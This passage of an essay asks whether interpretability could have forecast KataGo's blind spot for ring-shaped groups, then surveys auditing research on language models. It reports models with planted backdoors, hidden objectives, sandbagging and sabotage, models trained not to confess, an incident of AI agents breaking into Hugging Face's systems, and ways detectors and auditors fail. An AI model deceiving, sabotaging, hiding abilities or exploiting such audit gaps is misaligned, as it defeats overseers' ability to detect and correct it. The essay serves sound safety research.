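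The method also relied on comparing many networks, while KataGo's developers had one main line of networks. A researcher could train a few hundred small networks to judge groups on a small board, leave rings out of the training data, and look for internal signs that distinguish the networks that judge rings correctly from those that don't. But the same signs might not mean anything in a network as large as KataGo's.

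Li and colleagues also describe two related tests on language models. In a 2026 study of how a model performs a counting task, Wes Gurnee and colleagues used its attention patterns to propose a specific way to make it fail, then tested the idea with an input they call a visual illusion. Predicting KataGo's blind spots would have required a similar step from a mechanism to an input that disrupts it. In the other test, from 2025, Jing Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role in a model predict its errors on unfamiliar data better than features without one. This is somewhat at odds with the bracket experiment, so it isn't yet clear how much a forecaster should rely on causal tests.

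*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should use such predictions to design difficult tests for a particular model that target errors existing tests miss. The proposal is sensible, but it has only a few successful examples so far, and most are small.

### What tracing eye-counting in KataGo would have required

A researcher in 2021 could have started with pairs of boards, each with a long group that has an eye at one end. At the other end, the group would have a second eye on one board and a false eye on the other. KataGo's input marks areas that are safe whatever the opponent does, so the second eye would have to be one the opponent could still threaten. Otherwise, patching might only trace the difference between the boards back to that mark. The ownership output for the group's stones would show whether a patch had changed KataGo's evaluation of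 the group.

The analysis would have required little computation. Patching every channel of every block once on 50 pairs takes 512,000 runs, or a few minutes on good consumer hardware. Testing every connection between channels in neighbouring blocks takes about 128 million runs, or more than half a day. Even if the special code ran ten times slower, the analysis would use only a small part of the computation that went into the early adversary.

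The researchers would have needed much longer. Du did the ladder study during an internship, with help from others, and explained part of one ladder direction. The Sokoban team had to read 96 channels in a network of 1.29 million weights. KataGo's network has 10,240 combinations of block and channel, and Wu expects what it counts to be fuzzier than a box's path. A first look at eye-counting might have taken one person a few months. An account as detailed as the one for Sokoban would probably have taken more than a year, if it was possible at all. These are guesses, but the Redwood group's lack of progress on liberty counting suggests that they aren't too pessimistic.

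However, a forecast about rings wouldn't have needed the full account. The most useful experiment would have been to patch only the stones in the middle of a long group. If this changed KataGo's judgement of the stones at the far end, information about the eye would have to be passing along the group. Somebody who saw a count travel along a chain from both ends might well have wondered what happens when the chain closes into a ring. The overdriven Sokoban network, whose plan got stuck in a loop, shows that signals passing from square to square can go wrong on a closed path.

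Jesse Vig and colleagues had used activation patching on language models in 2020, so the basic tool was available. Path patching came only in late 2022, so a researcher in 2021 would have had to invent something similar to follow the count through the network. The researcher would most likely have produced an incomplete map like Du's, with perhaps a modest chance that it drew attention to rings. If it had, the researcher would have needed only a few edited boards to check whether KataGo misjudged rings.

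## Searching activations for failures nobody has named

Some methods search a network's activations for anything odd and leave a person to work out what it means. They don't need a concept to look for, as a probe does, or a behaviour to explain, as tracing a mechanism does, so a researcher using them in 2021 wouldn't have had to think of rings. But most of these methods can only search the positions they are given, and KataGo's self-play games hardly ever contained a dangerous ring. They were more likely to detect an attack under way than to find the flaw beforehand.

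| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Density model | Activations from ordinary games, then those from a new position | A score for how unusual the new activations are |
| Feature dictionary | Activations from millions of positions | Thousands of unnamed features, each with the boards that activate it most |
| Comparison of networks | Two networks and the same set of positions | The positions or channels on which they differ most |
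| Latent search | One position and a limit on how far its activations may move | A change to the activations that makes the output wrong |

### Unusual activations

Some of the people who later beat KataGo had already studied how an attack affects a network's activations. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against simulated robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up, yet it won 86 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. When the team hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of its games against the adversary, so seeing the blocker had caused its losses.

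The team then recorded 128 activations from the victim's network at each of 20,000 time steps against a normal opponent, and fitted a density model to them:

$$p(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here *z* is the list of activations. Each of the 20 terms describes a bell-shaped cluster with its own weight, centre and spread, so *p(z)* is low when the activations lie far from every cluster.

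The adversary produced the least likely activations of any opponent. But an opponent that moved at random produced activations that were nearly as unlikely, and it won less than 1 percent of its games in both the blocking game and sumo wrestling. In sumo between humanoid robots, normal opponents that the model hadn't seen produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent's. Unusual activations are therefore a poor predictor of whether the network is about to fail.

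On KataGo, the model would first need a smaller input. A whole block has 92,416 activations, and describing one cluster in full would take about 4.3 billion numbers. Averaging each channel over the board reduces the input to 256 activations but weakens any signal confined to a ring's stones. Scoring each point separately avoids weakening the signal in this way.

The researcher would then rank positions from self-play by strangeness and look at the top of the list. Few would contain rings, and those could rank below triple kos, bizarre openings and anything else KataGo rarely sees. The researcher could get more rings by generating boards with unusual shapes, but the model might flag nearly all of these boards only because they don't look like self-play.

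The density model might also rate a ring's activations as normal. If KataGo counts the same liberties repeatedly, the activations on the ring's stones may closely resemble those of a large, safe group. The same miscount would then cause both KataGo's error and the density model's.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid looking at activations. They start with a small set of trusted inputs, make many slightly altered copies of the network's weights, and record how the error on each input changes from copy to copy. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their errors should rise and fall together. The score of a new input *x* is its average correlation with the *n* trusted ones:

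$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

where *ℓ* is the error, *w* the altered weights, and *ŷ* the original network's own answer for *x*. A low score means that the trusted inputs can't explain the answer.

They tested this mainly on backdoors, planted behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In one language model, the trigger was a user who worked as a software engineer. The method reached an AUROC of 0.982, which is the chance that a random triggered case looks more anomalous than a random normal one. Four detectors that use activations scored between 0.454 and 0.761, and guessing would score 0.5.

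The results were weaker for rare triggers in image networks. The best version that judges inputs one at a time had an effectiveness rating of 0.93 when 5 percent of the training images contained the trigger, but only 0.63 when 0.1 percent did. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5.

This may fail on rings for a more basic reason. A backdoor adds a separate mechanism to the network, but KataGo may judge rings with the same mechanism it uses for every other group. In that case the errors would rise and fall together, and the method would treat the ring as normal. But a low score would suggest that KataGo has a separate signal for rings.

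### Features that exposed weaknesses in vision

Researchers have found a serious weakness through unlabelled features at least once. CLIP is an OpenAI network that matches images with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) reported that some CLIP neurons respond to one idea in several forms. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, gives the example of a neuron that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

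The researchers looked at the images that activated each neuron most and generated new images to activate it even more. One neuron responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". So they put "$$$" on a picture of a dog, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels in photographs often caused misclassifications too.

This meets the standard for an advance warning, because the neurons indicated which images CLIP would misclassify, and as what. The work dates from March 2021, when somebody could have tried the same method on KataGo. But the method missed some of what CLIP had learned. CLIP could often identify photographs from San Francisco, yet the researchers never found a neuron for the city.

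Later work on this weakness has mostly tried to repair it. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) suppressed features related to text, which raised CLIP's score from 0.54 to 0.79 on one set of misleadingly labelled images, but only from 0.66 to 0.72 and from 0.63 to 0.67 on two others. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced the problem to a few attention heads in the later layers and switched them off. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) recovered up to 46.9 percentage points of accuracy. All three started from a weakness people had known about for years.

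Researchers looking for unknown weaknesses now often use sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. *Position* (2025) argues that discovering unknown concepts is what these tools are good for. As *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) explains, the autoencoder rewrites the activations *x* as a longer list *h*, reconstructs them as *x̂*, and learns to minimize

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

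The second term keeps most entries at zero, as it does when training a probe. Here, that can help each entry represent one recognizable thing.

*BlueGlass* (2025) did this with an object-detection network. People looked at the 64 examples that activated each feature most, so they didn't have to suspect a particular cause of error in advance. One feature responded to hands. In some of its examples, the network reported a knife or a phone that was absent or hard to make out, apparently because there was a hand in the image.

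Two newer projects try to automate more of the search. *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations and gives them readable labels, whereas most earlier methods needed data the network already handled badly. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how features influence one another, then picks out the features a network relies on to recognize a class even though they rarely belong with that class. Applying this to KataGo would require knowing which groups really live, which is hard to determine when a group forms a ring.

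### What a dictionary of KataGo's features might contain

A dictionary trained on self-play would probably have no feature for rings. Suppose one game in a thousand has a dangerous ring of 30 stones that stays on the board for 50 of the game's 250 moves. Ring stones would then supply about one in 60,000 of the points used for training. If the dictionary has 4,096 features and uses 30 of them at each point, an average feature is active more than 400 times as often as a ring feature would be, so leaving out the ring feature would hardly affect the average error.

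Results on other networks also give reason for caution. Robert Huben and colleagues reported in 2024 that their autoencoders found only 9 of the 180 features that describe the board in an Othello network, although other autoencoders have since done better. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, autoencoders often find nothing on data unlike their training data, though they can help uncover mislabelled examples.

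The ring could still have turned up under another feature. If KataGo overcounts liberties on rings, a feature for "group with many liberties" should be very active on them, just as the feature for hands was active where there was no knife. A Go player looking through that feature's top 64 boards might notice a ring with only seven liberties and wonder why it was there. But groups that really have dozens of liberties might fill all 64 places. Looking only at groups in close capturing races would help, and it wouldn't require anyone to have thought of rings.

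### How often people rediscover planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of a network's faults, so it is hard to measure how well such tools find unknown ones. For *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted 12 faults in an image classifier. Each fault was triggered by a small patch, a change of visual style or an everyday object. For example, they relabelled some training images so that the network tended to classify any picture containing a fork as a cicada.

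Nine tools then generated images meant to reveal the triggers. For each tool, 100 people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. With the best tool, people picked correctly 49 percent of the time. None of the tools helped with the style triggers.

Images designed to activate the network's internal neurons helped less than those designed to activate its output for the wrong answer. The team also tried 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an image. Even on images that contained the trigger, most of these tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

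*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that set a new record on this test. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers, using any method. The five entries got 15 of 20 guesses right, and two named all four triggers.

These rates probably overstate how well the tools would find unknown faults, because the entrants knew that the faults existed and which wrong answer each one caused. The equivalent for KataGo would be to tell a researcher that some shape makes the network treat a dying group as alive, then ask them to pick that shape from eight options. According to the 2023 study, planted faults also tend to be unusually strong, so real ones may be much harder to find.

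Both entries that identified every trigger compared the faulty network with a clean one. Before the attack, there was no clean network to compare with KataGo, because its earlier versions and the other open programs misjudged rings too, so the fault wouldn't have shown up as a difference between them. Comparing versions in 2021 could still have exposed mistakes that only some of them made, such as the ladder that an older KataGo network read correctly and a stronger one misread.

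### Searching for harmful internal states

Another approach needs no example of the failure. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, start from an ordinary input and search for a small change to the activations that makes the output wrong. They then train the network to resist it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

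The early layers *f* turn the input *x<sub>i</sub>* into activations, and the later layers *g* turn these into an output. The search looks for the change *δ<sub>i</sub>* to these activations, no larger than *ε*, that makes the error *L* as large as possible. Training adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce that error.

They compared changing the activations with ordinary adversarial training, which changes the input, on an image network with eight planted faults. They measured how much each method improved the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Changing the activations improved it 68 percent more, both for unfamiliar attacks and for patch triggers, but only 1.5 percent more for triggers that were everyday objects. The ring has more in common with those objects, since it consists of ordinary stones in an ordinary position.

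A researcher applying this search to KataGo might start with a dying group and find that raising certain activations on its stones changes the ownership output from "captured" to "survives". A careful researcher might even recognize those activations as a liberty count. This would show that overcounting liberties can make KataGo predict that a dying group will survive, but it wouldn't show that ring-shaped groups cause the overcount.

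To learn that, the researcher would need a board that produces the altered activations. There may not be one, because, as Casper's team notes, real inputs can't produce every internal state. Even if a matching board exists, it would be hard to find, since Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions and a board can't be adjusted in small steps toward a match. The researcher could instead look for the closest match among self-play positions, but these contain hardly any rings.

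Training KataGo to resist such changes might not remove the flaw either. If a ring produces the same activations in the middle of the network as a safe group, the later layers will give the same output for both. A network trained to rate groups with those activations as less safe would start to underrate safe groups.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), a successor, searches in several directions at once. The paper states that this still covers only small, straight-line changes to the original activations, and that real attacks on language models probably take more complicated forms.

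An older proposal comes closer to what an advance warning needs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on how to find rare but unacceptable behaviour in advanced AI, lets the adversary describe a kind of input instead of constructing one. The chance of a failure is then roughly

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \max_\alpha P(\alpha)\, P(\text{failure} \mid \alpha)$$

where *α* is a description such as "KataGo has a large ring with few liberties". The output is therefore already a class of positions. But *P(α)* depends on the opponent. If KataGo fails on 90 percent of such rings and they appear in one game in a thousand, the product is 0.0009, which is easy to ignore. Against an adversary that produces a ring in nearly every game, it is close to 0.9. The method would also need something that can judge how KataGo behaves from a description alone, and nobody had that for Go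 in 2021.

### Raising an alarm during a game

An alarm has one big advantage over a search in advance, because the attacker supplies the ring and the detector only has to recognize normal play. The alarm goes off only once the attack is under way, but it might still save the game.

Researchers have built such detectors for simpler games. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained one on clean play of the video game Breakout and found that a backdoor's trigger produced distinctive activations no matter how well it blended into the picture. *PolicyGuard* (2026) checks an agent's behaviour step by step in seven games, including two that Gleave's team used. Both detectors look for planted behaviour, which may be easier to spot than a natural mistake.

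In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tried to detect illegal moves in an Othello network without training on labelled examples. They measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next, compared this with 2,000 legal games, and looked for a shift between the turns before a move and those after it. The AUROC was about 0.68 on the raw activations and 0.75 on the best autoencoder's features.

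An AUROC of 0.75 is better than guessing but far too low for a usable alarm. If the scores for legal and illegal moves followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm that falsely flagged 2 percent of legal moves would catch about 14 percent of illegal ones. An alarm that falsely flagged 0.1 percent of legal moves would catch fewer than 2 percent of illegal ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold using clean data alone, for example at the level that 2 percent of clean inputs exceed. KataGo makes about 125 moves in a typical game, so that threshold would cause two or three false alarms per game. That might be acceptable if each alarm only triggered a longer search. Searching 100 times as long on 2 percent of moves would roughly triple the total computation, and more search often doesn't save the ring.

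A person could save it, but wouldn't want to be called every few minutes. One false alarm in ten games seems tolerable, which is about 0.08 percent of moves.

In ordinary play, even that would produce mostly false alarms. Let *π* be the share of games with a dangerous ring, *h* the share of those games in which the alarm goes off, and *f* the share of other games in which it does. The proportion of alarms that are real is

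$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1 - \pi) f}$$

If *π* is 0.001 and *h* is 0.9, *f* must be about 0.8 percent, or roughly one false alarm in 15,000 moves, for one alarm in ten to be real. Against an opponent who tries to build a ring in every game, nearly all the alarms would be real even if *f* were much higher.

Someone reviewing old games for unknown flaws could be more patient. If only one flagged game in a hundred contained a ring, a sample of 10,000 games would give about 900 flagged games to review, nine of them with rings. Reviewing them is feasible, but KataGo would probably have won most of those nine games without anyone attacking the ring, so the reviewer could easily miss the flaw.

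The threshold would also have to come from suitable games. The ring adversary plays like a beginner from its first moves, so an alarm calibrated on self-play might go off long before a ring forms, and might also go off against every real beginner. Calibrating the alarm on games against weak players would remove many of these false alarms.

Finally, the alarm has to go off while KataGo can still save the group. In the games that Wang and colleagues measured, the last chance to save it came on average only about six to eight moves before the capture. The Othello detector needs the next three turns to score a suspicious move. That delay wouldn't matter if the alarm went off when the ring closed, which can be dozens of moves earlier, but an alarm that reacted only to the final mistake would be too late.

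## What the case says about auditing capable systems

KataGo's flaw survived years of heavy use, which suggests that other capable AI systems may have serious faults that ordinary testing misses. An audit is a systematic search for such faults. People who want auditors to study a system's internals can argue from KataGo in four steps:

1. A system that performs very well on average can still fail badly in rare situations.
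2. Auditors mostly test situations they have thought of, so they miss some of these failures.
3. The system's internals contain evidence of the failures that its outputs do not.
4. Auditors can read this evidence before anyone knows about the failure.

KataGo is good evidence that strong systems can have hidden flaws, but much weaker evidence that internal analysis will find them in time.

### Rare failures in strong systems

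Tseng and colleagues argue that it should be unusually easy to build a robust program for Go. KataGo plays far better than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The aim of the game is to resist an opponent, so playing well and playing safely don't fundamentally conflict. If a program with these advantages still loses to an opponent that plays like a beginner, skill probably doesn't guarantee safety in other areas either.

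People talk about KataGo because it failed, and one striking case can't show how common such flaws are. KataGo learned only from its own games, while language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn from text by millions of people, which may leave them with fewer gaps.

Even a tiny gap can matter in a system that many people use. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a million has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 conversations, but it would occur about a thousand times in a billion conversations.

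### What auditors think to test

Automated auditors can also focus too much on familiar ideas. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search language models for hidden behaviours. The agent found the hidden behaviour in 30.9 percent of runs when it could read test conversations that another program had already held with the model, compared with 35.5 percent when it could not. These conversations were mostly about a narrow range of dramatic situations, such as sabotage, and the agent relied on them too much and explored less on its own.

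This problem affects tests that somebody has to think up, but not every method that uses only outputs. The ring adversary, for example, found its attack without a hint. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts and had an AI model flag anything unexpected. This screening needs no list of suspected faults, but it can only flag what happens on the sampled prompts. In KataGo's self-play games, it would have come across very few dangerous rings.

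### Whether the internals hold extra evidence

In KataGo's case, the outputs were enough to show the error, so the activations could only have helped someone decide which boards to try.

Access to a model's internals matters more when the developer may be hiding something. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who sometimes answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers could detect this no better than by guessing, however many queries they made. Detection improved when the auditor could see the model's raw score and some of its hidden layers.

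They also trained probes to detect lies by four large language models. The average AUROC was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers.

Outputs alone can be almost enough to audit a small system. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in 24 models that predict outcomes for stroke patients from 25 facts about each patient. GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that could only query these predictors, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Giving it the weights of two other networks hardly improved its descriptions of them.

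Its reports still needed checking. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60 percent of those failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count. The planted flaws were also much easier to come across than a ring, since those that affected a subgroup covered 6 to 13 percent of patients.

### Reading the evidence in advance

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour from its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. Someone who understood KataGo in this sense could have predicted its weakness to the ring. Researchers have had a few small successes of this kind. For example, they used what they learned from a neuron in CLIP to fool the model with dollar signs.

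But tools that work on familiar cases may fail on new ones. When Goyal and colleagues tested their lie probes on kinds of lie absent from the training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, the probes performed close to chance on two of the models. Training on more examples usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, perhaps because they had overfitted to the original ones.

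A liberty probe could fail on rings in the same way. The auditor would then have to work out whether the probe or KataGo had made the mistake.

More sophisticated readers can also have blind spots. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned (further trained) oracles that fail to report particular concepts. An auditor who relied on such an oracle could miss a flaw even if the evidence was in the activations.

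### How language models differ from KataGo

| | KataGo | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The rules determine who won | People or another model often have to judge |
| Activations | About 3.7 million for one position | About 655 million for 1,000 tokens in Llama 3.3 70B |
| Possible inputs | About 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions | About as many texts of only 34 tokens |
| Cost of an attacker | 5 to 26 percent of the victim's training | Often much less, because existing models can write the attacks |
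| Origin of the weakness | Accidental | Planted in most audit experiments |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B is a Meta model used in several of the experiments below.

Go's exact rules helped both the adversary, which could learn from wins and losses, and testers, who could edit a board knowing that the correct answer stayed the same. An attacker that tries to make a language model behave badly needs a judge to decide whether it has succeeded, and may learn to fool the judge instead. Text is also harder to edit cleanly than a board, because changing one phrase can change the tone, topic and implied speaker at once.

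The cost of the Go attacks doesn't carry over directly to language models. If a language model cost $100 million to train, an attacker at 5 percent of that cost would take $5 million. But the ring adversary had to learn Go from random weights, while an AI agent that attacks a language model can already write. The agents in *AuditBench* wrote about 25,000 tokens per investigation. Karvonen and colleagues paid roughly one or two dollars for each behaviour they investigated.

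The most important difference may be where the weakness came from. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training the model further, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may change only a small, readable part of the network. A model can sometimes describe its planted behaviour, too. Many of the *AuditBench* models disclosed theirs when asked directly, until the researchers trained them not to.

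As far as anyone can tell, KataGo rated ring-shaped groups as safe even when they were about to be captured, and it had no hidden knowledge to the contrary. So even a perfect translation of its activations into English might only have read "this group will live".

### Searching for planted behaviour

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its scoring, hid this objective, and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

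That supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't isolate the value of reading activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools helped in this auditing game by leading auditors back to the training data. KataGo's training games were public, but hardly any of them would have contained a dangerous ring of stones.

AI agents later played the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools won 13 percent of the time. It tended to fixate on early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. The company had used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may be too high.

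Natural language autoencoders gave a clearer gain from activations alone. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic found that auditors with this tool but no training data identified the hidden motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

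That is a large improvement, though the auditors still failed in about six of every seven attempts. The descriptions also sometimes contain invented details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that training these tools for longer can make them worse at some auditing tasks.

Auditors did much worse when another team was trying to mislead them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a blue team could recognize models that hid their abilities during tests. A red team made two such models and three harmless ones with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five correctly. Probes had flagged one of the models that hid their abilities, but they also reacted to the distracting habits.

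The blue team then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer was enough to bring out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Tests after the game suggested other promising methods. Taylor and colleagues warn that success in those later tests is weak evidence because everyone already knew the answers, and the same problem affects any study of KataGo's rings today.

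Outputs were enough to identify saboteurs in an easier auditing game. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to review the results and correctly separated the three saboteurs from two harmless models.

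The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three. The auditor had usually flagged the individual transcripts that showed the problem, but averaging the scores hid that evidence. A test of KataGo's overall accuracy would have hidden its blind spot for rings for the same reason.

### The newest benchmark

*AuditBench* allows a broader comparison. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

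With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without using the target's internals. It had a second AI model write many unfinished texts for the target to complete.

Tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on some of the easier models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

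In one version of the model, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs without a sparse autoencoder. With one, it noticed features related to regulation, asked the model about specific policies, and found the bias in eight runs. But it found the bias in 15 runs with each of two tools that used only the model's outputs.

In other cases, the agent saw relevant features but failed to interpret them. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator, and today's stronger models might do better with the same evidence.

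Better tools can also make audits more successful. Sheshadri's team tried steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations as it writes. Steering towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the models confessed to faults they didn't have. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) changed only activations that fell on the dishonest side of a boundary. With this method, the agent discovered hidden behaviours twice as often in their tests on *AuditBench*.

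*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven models it tested, with a method that retrains a limited part of the network. Six other *AuditBench* models had failed a preliminary check of whether they reliably showed their supposed behaviour.

Several of the best results from internal access therefore came from changing the model and watching what it did. This method still requires access to the network, but it is closer to running an experiment than to reading information directly from the network's internals.

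### Flaws that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted, which makes their experiment more like KataGo's case. In one example, parameter names caused the model Gemma 3 27B to misread a short function for generating random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

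The researchers then tested whether looking at a model's internals helps predict the effect of such edits. An AI agent read a conversation and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions of agents from any of the three model families tested. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but that didn't help either.

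The tools' descriptions usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never how one caused the other. For edits that changed the behaviour, the causal link appeared in the autoencoder's descriptions only 0.6 percent of the time. Similarly, nobody has shown that KataGo's channels M4 and K15 cause the misjudgement.

This result is limited evidence about advance warnings because the agents already knew which behaviour to explain and could not change any activations. In a discussion of the work, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and that more sophisticated ones may be easier to see in the activations. They still think the tools can be valuable, but would treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

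I know of no comparable experiment in which auditors had to find an unknown, accidental flaw as rare as the ring.

 Most published audits test tools on planted behaviour because the researchers then know the right answer.

### Should outside auditors see inside?

Recent laws in New York City, California and the EU require some audits or related assessments, so what auditors are allowed to see is now a practical question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, which lets auditors send inputs and study outputs, from white-box access, which includes the activations, weights and architecture. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion and for a short time. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes similar limits for models that are not yet public.

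Supporters of deeper access argue that high-stakes questions may require it, because a model or its developer could make the outputs look harmless. They can also point to how little access outsiders sometimes get. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

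Companies object that access to internals could expose trade secrets and private data. Access can also make an audit look better than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), an AI auditor given internal evidence used it in its reports, but tied its claims less closely to the source text. It could write plausible reports even when the evidence had been shuffled so that it no longer matched the case.

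KataGo is a strong example for anyone who would rather fund trained attackers than internal analysis. Attackers found the ring, its later variants and the gift attack using only queries to the network. They also produced complete games, which are much harder to dispute than a pattern of activations. Tseng and colleagues include the resources needed to train a successful attacker in their definition of robustness, so an attack also measures how much protection a defence provides.

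An attacker that finds no exploit may have stalled in training even though exploits exist. One that succeeds may keep using the easiest exploit, as the first adversary against KataGo did by getting it to pass too early, and so may miss others. For language models, the auditor must also decide what counts as a successful attack.

On present evidence, it seems best to combine internal analysis with attackers and tests of outputs, and to spend most of the money on the latter two. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors who can't get deeper access might negotiate for more data or computing power instead. How well this works depends on the task. More data and a larger probe helped most in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, but they could not replace access to the model's internals when a developer falsified its answers.

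### A combined procedure

Auditors could examine a system's internals to find suspicious classes of input, test those classes with edited inputs, and use an attacker to measure the damage. These methods all exist, but nobody seems to have used all of them on KataGo.

The auditors would start by training a liberty probe on ordinary groups and collecting the positions where it is most wrong. A Go player would sort these into classes, such as long snaking groups, large rings and groups joined by bamboo joints. The list should also include some odd shapes chosen at random. If the program fails on the shapes found with the probe no more often than on the random ones, the probe isn't helping.

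Next, for each class, the auditors would make pairs of boards that differ in shape but have the same correct answer. Testing 100 classes with 100 pairs each, in all eight rotations and reflections, would take 160,000 network evaluations, fewer than KataGo makes in a typical game at 1,600 visits per move. A class would stay on the list only if the predictions differed substantially within its pairs, and the auditors would record whether KataGo overrates or underrates the group.

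The probe would mainly save expert time. If a fraction *h* of the classes on a list are faulty, the auditors must test about 1/*h* classes, on average, to find the first fault. If each class takes three hours to prepare and 2 percent of random shapes are faulty, the search takes about 150 hours. If the probe raises the share to 20 percent, the search takes about 15 hours. A probe that takes two working weeks to build would then be worthwhile, but a year spent tracing the full mechanism would not, at least for this purpose.

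The attacker comes last because training it takes the most compute. For rings, the auditors could first start games from positions that already contain one, to see whether an opponent can exploit the error. Tests on edited boards can't show how often an attacker can create a ring, or whether more search would keep KataGo from losing, so the auditors would then train the attacker in games that start from an empty board.

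With a language model, researchers could use a feature or a description of an activation to identify a suspect class of inputs, then test it with edited prompts. An AI agent playing different users could then measure how often the behaviour occurs and how much harm it does. A person should read the worst conversations as well as the averages, because Treutlein's team caught two of its three saboteurs that way.

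The auditors should also train at least one attacker without using the list of suspected weaknesses. A list based on liberties would probably have missed the gift attack, and perhaps also the attack involving rings if KataGo's mistake there isn't in counting liberties.
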